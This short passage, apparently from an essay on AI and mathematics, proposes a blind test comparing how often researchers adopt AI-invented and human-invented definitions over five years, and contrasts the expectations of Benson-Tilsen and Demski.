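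Mathematicians could test for understanding without first deciding what it is. They could collect new definitions from AI systems and from people working on the same problems, hide who wrote each one, and count how often other researchers used it over the next five years. Benson-Tilsen expects the AI definitions to do clearly worse. Demski, who thinks inventing abstractions will become part of proving harder theorems, has reason to expect them to catch up.
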